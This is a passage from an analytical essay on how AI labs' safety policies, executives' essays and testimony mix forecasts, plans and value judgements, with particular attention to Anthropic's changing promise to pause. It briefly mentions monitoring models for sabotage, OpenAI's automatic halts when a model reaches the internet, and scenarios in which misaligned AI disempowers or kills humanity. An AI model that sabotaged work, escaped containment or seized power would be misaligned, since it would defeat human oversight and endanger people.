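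In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only some labs applied them. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones, but not how many labs would have to do so or who would check. It is also unclear whether the company was predicting its own behaviour or giving itself permission not to adopt the protocols.

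Rivals' behaviour affects the value of some safeguards much more than others. If three labs have equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, a thief will steal from that one, so expensive security at the other two achieves little. But a lab that monitors its own models for sabotage reduces the risk from those models whatever its rivals do. A framework could make security measures depend on what rivals do and keep monitoring unconditional.

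Meta's February 2025 framework built a comparison with rivals into its threshold for critical risk. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it could stop being critical once a competitor released something equally dangerous.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic said its new policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the commitment covered both development and deployment.

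Even then, the policy had exceptions that depended on what rivals did. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version added a broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become overall and press the US government to act. In its current policy, Anthropic describes the previous one as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which makes the earlier policy sound stricter than it was.

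| Version | Changes that affect when Anthropic would stop |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the promise, adds a threshold for AI research, and replaces fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far enough from the thresholds |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
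| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security must withstand |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry, and ties promises to delay to rivals' progress and safeguards |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarifies that AI research tools do not meet the threshold if they merely offset a slowdown from other causes |

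Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported that Anthropic told Business Insider in a statement that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were to blame. An appendix commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the AI research threshold, so some reports went too far in suggesting that nothing was left of the promise.

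In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument about its own models. It will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as the competitors'.

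Anthropic has no obligation to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, or against one whose safeguards it can't assess. OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a rival, by contrast, was meant for dangerous races like these. The condition that all competitors have strong safeguards also gets harder to meet as their number grows. If Anthropic thought that each of four competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

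Anthropic writes that in other circumstances it "would strongly consider pausing". Outsiders can infer very little from this about what it will do, because any company is free to pause its own training. Still, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

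The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone, with the company's plans in one column of a table and its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" in the next. Anthropic mostly writes "we will" in the plans and "a frontier developer should" in the recommendations. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work. It recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

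This is clearer, although the column of plans also contains forecasts. Anthropic writes there that it broadly expects "to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI", which is partly a prediction about its rivals. It is also hard to tell how firm the plans are. A footnote describes the column as a summary of commitments, but some items come from a roadmap whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments".

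Anthropic also has to explain its reasoning if it goes ahead partly because other labs' models are dangerous anyway. If it considers the industry-wide risk from AI to be high, it must publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards and explain how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Publishing the argument gives rivals and outside experts a chance to correct the facts, though every lab could still make the same argument at the same time.

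### Whether Anthropic cannot pause alone or thinks it should not

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite when announcing it. Ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others that models had become dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models need. For the last reason, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

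These are good reasons not to promise to build the safeguards, but weaker reasons not to promise to pause, because a company that can't build a safeguard can still stop training. Anthropic could always have complied with the old rule on its own by pausing, although it might have lost an enormous amount by doing so. It now writes of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it seems to mean that it should not make that commitment.

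Anthropic argues for this in the policy's introduction. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but says it "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". So the decision depends on a forecast that rivals would carry on, for which Anthropic gives no probability, and on a forecast that pausing would do more harm than good if they did.

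Anthropic has some evidence that rivals respond to what it does. In the same announcement, it says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks, and notes that some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic apparently expects rivals to copy its safeguards but not to join it in a pause. This may be right, since a filter is a much smaller burden on a company than six months without a new model. But the policy contains no estimate of how rivals would respond to a pause, even though much depends on it.

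In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), more openly conflates what is likely with what is desirable. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives a single list of reasons for both claims.

### The critics' case

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

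"Broke" is probably too strong, because Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, announced this revision publicly, and withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. But the timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Competition was also easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause is not much use if it holds only when the company has little to lose by pausing.

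The critics' more serious complaint is that Anthropic now uses a prediction about competitors to justify continuing development. Anthropic makes the prediction itself, and it stands to lose a great deal of money if it predicts that rivals would show restraint. OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest when it judges rivals under its Charter. Nobody can test Anthropic's prediction while the company continues, because nobody sees what rivals would have done if it had paused. Other labs can also cite Anthropic's policy as evidence that Anthropic wouldn't pause alone either.

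In Anthropic's defence, an unconditional promise to pause would be reckless if the forecast is right, and a promise that the company would abandon under pressure gives the public false assurance. But Anthropic had other options besides an unconditional pause and the present policy. Under the October 2024 version, it would pause unless it found that a rival was passing a threshold without proper safeguards. Under the 2026 version, it makes no promise to pause unless it finds strong evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. The two versions depend on much the same forecasts, but when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be, only the 2024 version commits Anthropic to pause.

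### OpenAI's safety cases

A lab can also deal with unclear evidence by requiring an argument that it is safe to proceed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

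When a lab relies on a capability threshold, ambiguous test results can leave it free to continue because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A safety case requires the lab to show that the model is safe, so the same results would count against continuing if someone had the power to reject the case. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. It had stated what labs ought to do but had not yet committed itself to a definite standard.

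OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a more concrete account of current practice. OpenAI divides its safeguards between research, staff use, and public release, and reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. It trains frontier models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

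These measures reduce the risk from OpenAI's own models whatever its rivals do, so they don't depend on forecasts about them. However, being able to stop a model in 35 seconds doesn't determine who would give the order or on what evidence. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training earlier in the autumn, which at least showed that it was willing to stop.

OpenAI's more demanding proposals, like Anthropic's, depend on what rivals do. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. It argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

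### One clause rewritten

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* states a plan and a forecast separately, so readers can see what the lab intends to do and how likely it thinks it is to succeed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outside researchers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic wrote that it "will establish" the method, but that it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding because research progress is hard to predict. A numerical probability would have been more precise. Anthropic finished the work on 6 October.

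Anthropic could treat its decision about pausing in the same way. The current clause is "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A version with invented figures might read:

| Kind of claim | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|
| Forecast | If we paused training for six months because our safeguards were not ready, there is an 80 percent chance that a rival would pass the same threshold in that time with weak safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 6 percent. If all our rivals held back, it would be 2 percent. If we carried on, it would be 5 percent. |
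| Value judgement | We care more about the total risk to the world than about our share of the market, and we would give up revenue to reduce that risk. |
| Plan | We will carry on for now. We will publish these estimates every three months, with our evidence, and we will pause if the 80 percent figure falls below 75 percent while the others stay the same. |

If there is an 80 percent chance that rivals would continue, the total risk of pausing would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 percent, slightly worse than the 5 percent risk of carrying on. At 70 percent, the risk would be 4.8 percent, and pausing would be better. The two options are equally risky at 75 percent. Readers who accept the value judgement could still argue that Anthropic has misjudged its rivals, and a rival could lower the chance that rivals continue by making a verifiable promise to pause.

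## Executives' essays and published scenarios, 2024 to 2026

The heads of AI companies also write personal essays about the future, which, unlike safety frameworks, don't commit them to anything. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) in September 2024 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says nearly 600,000 people have read the second essay. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* came out in October 2024 and is about ten times as long as *The Intelligence Age*. A year later, three members of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, published *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), probably the most open defence of inevitability by anyone in the industry.

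These essays contain every kind of claim, often within a few lines of each other.

| What the essay contains | Writer | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that work out "novel insights" will "likely" arrive in 2026 | Altman, 2025 | Forecast with a date but no number |
| Too little infrastructure will lead to wars over AI | Altman, 2024 | Conditional forecast |
| "building a brain for the world" | Altman, 2025 | Plan, already under way |
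| "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence" | Altman, 2025 | Wish |
| Powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 | Amodei | Conditional forecast |
| 20 percent annual growth in poor countries is "a dream scenario" | Amodei | Hope that depends on success |
| AI agents that replace human workers "will inevitably be created" | Barnett and colleagues | Inevitability claim |
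| "We should be glad." | Barnett and colleagues | Value judgement |

### Altman's two essays

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman hedges claims that readers could soon check. He writes that 2026 "will likely see" AI with new insights and that 2027 "may see" robots doing tasks in the real world. The forecast for 2026 has come true, most visibly in mathematics. He drops most of the hedges when he looks further ahead. Intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant" in the 2030s, progress "will keep accelerating", and the world will get richer so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before. The essay roughly fits Krizan and Windschitl's suggestion that wishes have less influence on people who know that events will prove them right or wrong. But one essay can't show that wishes caused this pattern, and Altman may just find the 2030s easier to predict in outline than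 in detail.

Some of the conditions are easy to miss. Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy we can "theoretically have anything else", but he puts a major condition, "and good governance", in brackets. He also writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", borrowing a phrase that Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used in 1954 about electricity, which is still metered in households.

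Journalists and bloggers disagreed about what Altman had claimed. TechRadar reported that he had revealed that AGI "is now inevitable". He never uses that word in the essay, but it is a fair reading of his first line, "we are past the event horizon", since nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can come back. Ars Technica summed up the essay as "AI is all upside", which is less fair, since Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away" and thinks that the safety issues still need solving. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Mowshowitz also states his forecast flatly, without a probability.

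*The Intelligence Age* is shorter and grander, and its most concrete forecast is about infrastructure. Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported Altman's warning that computing power had to become cheaper, because if AI remained scarce, wars could break out over it and it could become a tool for the rich. This might be true, but OpenAI also needed to buy computing power itself. The company was raising more than $6 billion at the time, and Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman wrote the essay to help close the funding round, to get ahead of a backlash against it, or because he had spare time. Nobody outside the company can tell. Readers also disagreed about what sort of text it was. McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, noted that the academic Ethan Mollick called it a victory lap and TechCrunch called it speculative, and proposed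 "conviction" instead.

### Amodei's "if everything goes right"

Amodei says at the start that he will describe a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right", and that his descriptions will be guesses. He thinks powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he sets the timing aside. He assumes that millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners exist, and asks what they could do in the following five to ten years.

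Amodei explains his reasoning best for biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and many could have been made years earlier, which suggests to him that talent is the bottleneck. He thinks that far more talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. But cells take time to grow and some experiments must be done in sequence, so he doubts that anyone could do 100 years of biology in one year. His argument is stronger for laying out steps specific enough for a biologist to dispute.

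He grows less confident with each topic. He is less sure that AI can make poor countries rich than that it can cure diseases, because economies depend on people and are full of corruption. He says the growth rate he would like to see is "not what happens by default". He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy, whose triumph he calls "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also concedes that some people may not find his vision desirable, because it embodies political choices they don't share.

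An essayist accused of passing off hopes as forecasts can reasonably reply that the essay describes what could happen if things go well, and that people need to know what they would be working towards. Conditional forecasts are legitimate, and Amodei mostly labels his as conditional. This defence is weaker for Altman, who seldom states the condition, and it fails for Mechanize, whose founders think the outcome will be the same whether we like it or not.

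Even in Amodei's case, readers need to know how likely the conditions are. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that powerful AI arrives by 2030, a 30 percent chance that everything then goes right, and a 60 percent chance that his forecast for biology holds if it does. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 9 percent. A reader who remembers only that AI will double the human lifespan has forgotten all three conditions. Amodei gives no probability for the first two.

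Amodei says he usually talks about risks because people can still do a lot about them, whereas AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem "inevitable" to him, barring a disaster. Near the end of the essay, though, he writes that the good world will take "a huge amount of effort and struggle". Both can be true if some benefits are inevitable and others are not, but he doesn't say which are which. He attributes the inevitability to "powerful market forces", which include his own company. Amodei wrote more about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* and later essays.

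### Mechanize's case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil state their claims openly under consecutive headings, "Full automation is inevitable" and "Full automation is desirable", so a reader can accept either and reject the other. The three came to their new company, Mechanize, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI, a move Fortune called a dramatic shift. According to Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering*, the company's immediate goal is to build training environments for AI and "accelerate progress toward a fully automated economy".

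Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that people working separately keep inventing the same things. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, money and professional armies, although their populations had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but can't keep from reaching the valley floor.

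These cases show that no particular inventor was necessary, since Gray would have sold telephones if Bell had given up. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so the cases don't show that inventors, investors and governments together could not have stopped a technology. To address this, Barnett and colleagues turn to technologies that people did try to stop. They argue that countries could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, but could not hold back nuclear weapons, which had none. They accept human cloning as a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little.

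Drago, who co-founded another AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. If a society develops a technology, the technology must have been decisive, and if the society declines to, either the technology was not decisive or the society needs more time. This is a bit harsh, because a decisive, feasible technology that every country had refused for a century would count against Barnett and colleagues. But they never say how long the refusal would have to last. Drago's own evidence includes the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but not on carts, and renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete. Renewable energy is the better example for AI, because people saw a harmful technology becoming dominant and paid for an alternative.

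Drago also thinks it odd that Mechanize is recruiting. Its essay ends, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago says people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything about it. But Barnett and colleagues never claimed that the date was fixed. They grant that people can delay a technology and say the only real choice is whether to hasten it.

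If the only choice is when full automation arrives, its inevitability doesn't show whether sooner is better. Suppose it arrives in 2045 without Mechanize and in 2043 with it. About 60 million people die every year, so if automation brings medical cures, getting them two years earlier could matter enormously. But governments might also use those two years to work out how to support people without wages. Barnett and colleagues write that the upside "will likely far exceed the costs" and describe longer lives, an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy, but they describe hardly any of the costs. The AI researcher Kulveit complained that this part "sounds like misleading PR", and that the determinism ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together.

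### Barkett's four rhetorical operations

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. He treats both as attempts to build a sociotechnical imaginary, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that science and technology can supposedly attain. The idea combines a value judgement (the future is desirable) with a forecast (we can get there). Barkett worries that once a vision becomes established, people stop seeing it as one option among several. He finds four operations that both essays share.

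Barkett uses the term "self-exemption move" for a writer's denying that he is a prophet and then prophesying. Amodei writes that he dislikes AI leaders who sound like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict the end of most diseases. Barkett anticipates the objection that this is ordinary hedging. He replies that real hedges narrow the claims that follow, and he thinks Amodei's do not. But Amodei's claims do get narrower as he moves from biology to government, where he won't say that success is likely.

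Teleological naturalization means presenting the result of particular people's decisions as the next step in history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes "the path to the Intelligence Age". Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that exists whether or not anyone walks there. This criticism has some merit, since Altman's summary of the research, "deep learning worked", leaves out everyone who chose to fund it. But Altman also says the path is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", which makes it depend partly on something people can withhold.

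In qualified acknowledgment, a writer admits a problem and then quickly explains why nobody needs to worry about it. Barkett's example is Altman's passage on lost jobs, where Altman writes that most jobs will change more slowly than people think and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The criticism is convincing here because the risks he acknowledges don't change his predictions or recommendations.

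The last operation is implicit indispensability, in which the writer makes the company seem essential without advertising it. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, and neither writer discusses rivals or revenue. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, but there are three, plus one in the acknowledgements. A larger problem is that he treats saying little about Anthropic as promotion. Praising Anthropic on every page would also have been promotion, so it is hard to see what Amodei could have written that Barkett would not count as promotion.

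Barkett also misreads "eternal 1991", Amodei's name for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. He says the essay ends by projecting those values as permanent, but Amodei wrote that a strategy for democracies "could optimistically lead to" such a world and that getting there would be very difficult. Barkett's discussion of inevitability relies on the essay's closing pages, but Amodei's remark about the basic development of AI would have been better evidence.

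Barkett infers from the similarity of the two essays that a lab's position pushes its leader to write this way, since competitors have reasons to sound different. He admits that imitation could explain part of the similarity and that no comparable company offers a contrasting case. Two essays from the same autumn are very thin evidence for a structural claim. Barkett also says he studied the essays as texts and not their reception, so he can call them attempts to establish a vision but can't say whether they succeeded. Altman's phrase may have caught on inside his own company, since OpenAI named the blog of its Strategic Futures team *Intelligence Age*. The team asks how to restructure free society while "accommodating the emergence of transformative AI", but again doesn't ask whether it should emerge.

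### Inevitability among the critics

People other than lab executives also describe AI in ways that leave little room for choice. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen celebrates faster technology and free markets in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants AI research to serve marginalised communities and defends their right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three, in the form of doom, a market utopia or entrenched inequality.

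Oldenburg and Papyshev are right that each group describes a future that will arrive unless people follow the group's advice. But a forecast that something will happen unless governments act is conditional, and anyone who makes it believes that governments have a choice. MIRI proposes an international "off switch" for AI development, which suggests it thinks development can be stopped. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that DAIR says technology can be reshaped or rejected. Their charge of determinism fits Andreessen better, though even he worries that regulators could get in the way.

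MIRI has a different weakness, which is that it gives no probability when it writes that misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". The claim is conditional on misalignment, but like Altman's sentences about the 2030s, it doesn't include a likelihood. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each group, and they say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

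*VET* (Morris, 2026) offers a way to compare such accounts. It sorts writing about AI by roughly whether AI is good or bad (valence), how well it works (effectiveness) and where it is heading (trajectory). This separates the value judgement from the forecasts. An enthusiast and a pessimist may agree that AI works extremely well and is improving fast, and disagree only about whether it is good.

### Writers who label their claims

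Some writers state which kind of claim they are making. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that their title is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that its effects will take time to spread. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

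Readers have mostly remembered the word "normal" without the essay's definition of it. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell admired the label as a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". A reviewer in Prospect was "deeply sympathetic" to the argument but worried about what "normal" suggests. When Kapoor gave a talk for the Internet Archive in January 2026, his host introduced the idea as "plain old, boring, normal technology", a description that would not have suited electricity in 1900. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) does quote the three-part definition and identifies the parts it disputes. It also suggests, without data, that the essay may be popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which amounts to accusing its readers of desirability bias.

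Narayanan and Kapoor share some of the blame for this confusion, because they labelled three claims separately but used the word "normal" for all of them. Someone who calls AI "normal" could be describing how it works today, predicting what it will be like in the 2030s, or asking governments to stay calm, and listeners have to guess which.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, could also lead readers to confuse likely outcomes with desirable ones. It follows an imaginary American lab month by month and has two endings. In one, the lab keeps racing and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were aiming for accuracy, not making a recommendation, and that they did not endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending. They needed to tell readers this because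 a happy ending looks like advice. They were less careful with the title. Several of them thought the key breakthroughs would more likely come after 2027, but readers will remember the year in the title more easily than those estimates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no recommendations, which is the safest way to avoid conflating likely and desirable outcomes. It reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, describes progress by 2030 as anything from a plateau to a sharp acceleration, and leaves policy to governments. Bengio, who chairs the report, evidently has opinions about what should happen, since he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he expressed them separately. Choosing which risks to review still involves values, but a reader who dislikes Bengio's politics can still use the report.

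Labeling forecasts and recommendations separately helps people who disagree about the future work together. In November 2025, members of both camps wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). They still disagreed about how soon AI might transform the world, but they agreed that nobody should let AI control critical systems on its own, that developers should be open about their work and submit to independent audits, and that governments should track progress and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. They would have had little to discuss if they had treated their forecasts as settling what to do.

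In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. In 2025 the group had moved its dates later, and it now moved them much earlier, while dreading the outcome throughout. Forecasts based on evidence should change in this way, regardless of what the forecaster wants. The forecast is also conditional on there being no such slowdown, although a government would find it more useful to know how far a slowdown would push back the date.

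In the same week, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, and still recommend making society more resilient. Resilience is useful whether change is fast or slow, so it isn't necessarily suspicious that their recommendations hardly changed when their forecast did. Readers would need to know what evidence would make them drop the policy to tell whether it depends on the forecast at all.

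### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can help cause the event it describes. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 that, like any bank, could not turn all its assets into cash in a day. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. By the evening the rumour is true, and each depositor could claim to have predicted correctly. Merton also noted the reverse case, in which a prediction fails because people act to prevent what it describes.

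Both are self-affecting forecasts, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) works out the mathematics for machine-learning models. If a lender's model rates a borrower as risky, the lender charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The lender can retrain the model on the new data, but the new model changes people's behaviour again. The paper defines a stable point as a model that fits the data produced by its own use. It proves that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model and the lender's measure of error meets certain conditions. It also shows that a stable model need not be the one with the lowest error overall.

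The same idea applies to a published forecast. Suppose an executive announces a probability *p* that somebody will build AGI by 2032. Suppose also that the real chance would be 20 percent if everyone had announced zero, and that every 10 percentage points announced add 6 points to the real chance by attracting money and staff. The real chance is then 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

| Announced | Real chance afterwards |
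|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 32% | about 39% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% |

An executive who announces a 20 percent chance will be too low, and one who keeps correcting the figure will gradually approach 50 percent, the fixed point, which is the only announced figure that matches the chance it produces. Announcing 80 percent exaggerates the chance but also raises it to 68 percent, so the forecast looks more accurate in hindsight than it was when made.

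If people respond more sharply, there can be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that are correct once announced. Suppose investors fund the work only if the announced chance of AGI is at least 50 percent, and the real chance is 80 percent with their money and 20 percent without it. An executive could then announce either 20 or 80 percent and be right. Evidence about the technology, however extensive, gives no basis for choosing between them. An executive who wants AGI will naturally pick 80 percent, and even a perfect record of such forecasts would not show that a preference had influenced them.

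Warnings can make the outcomes they predict less likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.6 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the announced probability, because alarmed governments take precautions. The accurate announcement is then 40 percent. Someone who announces 80 percent lowers the chance to 20 percent and will probably look like a crank. People who fear AI therefore have a reason to exaggerate too.

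### When a prediction is partly an act

These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no measurements of how much an essay by a lab executive changes the odds of anything. A prediction can influence the outcome only if the audience believes the speaker and controls something the outcome depends on, such as money, labour or law. People believe an astronomer who predicts an eclipse, but they control nothing that the eclipse depends on. If a depositor shouts that the bank is failing, other depositors may believe it and withdraw their money, which can make the bank fail.

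Altman's warning about infrastructure was public, and its readers included people who could pay for data centres. Mechanize's prediction came with a job advertisement, and Drago suspects that the company insists on inevitability because it needs scarce, talented staff to believe in it. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a writer at the newsletter Faster, Please! thought Altman meant "to inform and also persuade", starting with his essay's soothing title. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Altman said he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, for "the first time in like more than a decade". He was hardly making a forecast, but he spoke as if superintelligence were almost achieved.

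Altman's forecast that AI would have new insights in 2026 was partly a plan, since he runs one of the companies that were trying to build such systems. The forecast came true, which is good evidence that OpenAI and its competitors can do what they set out to do, but weaker evidence that Altman can predict things he doesn't control, such as whether the resulting wealth will reach ordinary people.

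A prediction can influence people even when the speaker has no product to sell. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now". He based this recommendation on a forecast that AI would obviously outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. If medical schools had taken his advice, there would be fewer radiologists today, and hospitals would have had to give more radiology work to machines, which might have made his prediction seem right.

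Speakers can avoid much of this by stating the response they expect along with the forecast. In the example with two fixed points, the executive could say there is a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2032 if investors stay away and an 80 percent chance if they invest. Investors would then know that the decision was theirs, and could ask whether they wanted AGI by 2032.

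## Testimony and government strategy: the language of a race, 2023 to 2026

Witnesses who testify to a legislature are speaking to people who can pass laws. In the US Congress, they can be prosecuted for knowingly false statements, though not for forecasts that turn out wrong. Lawmakers also ask them what the government should do, a subject that many executives' essays avoid. Readers can therefore use testimony to check whether a lab's requests follow from its forecasts.

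### What the labs told Congress

| Witness | Predicted | Called desirable | Asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate, May 2023 | An effect on jobs, and possibly serious harm from AI | Better jobs, and AI that helps with humanity's biggest problems | An agency to license the most capable models, safety standards and independent audits |
| Amodei, Senate, July 2023 | A substantial risk that AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks within two to three years | An American lead, with dangerous technology kept from people who would misuse it | Control of the chip supply, testing and audits of new models, and money for the science of testing |
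| Altman, Senate, May 2025 | A fairly small American lead over China | Continued American leadership | Energy, data centres and light regulation |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, House committee on China, June 2025 | Truly transformative AI by about the end of 2026 | Democracies building it first, and safely | Stronger chip export controls, federal testing and transparency rules |

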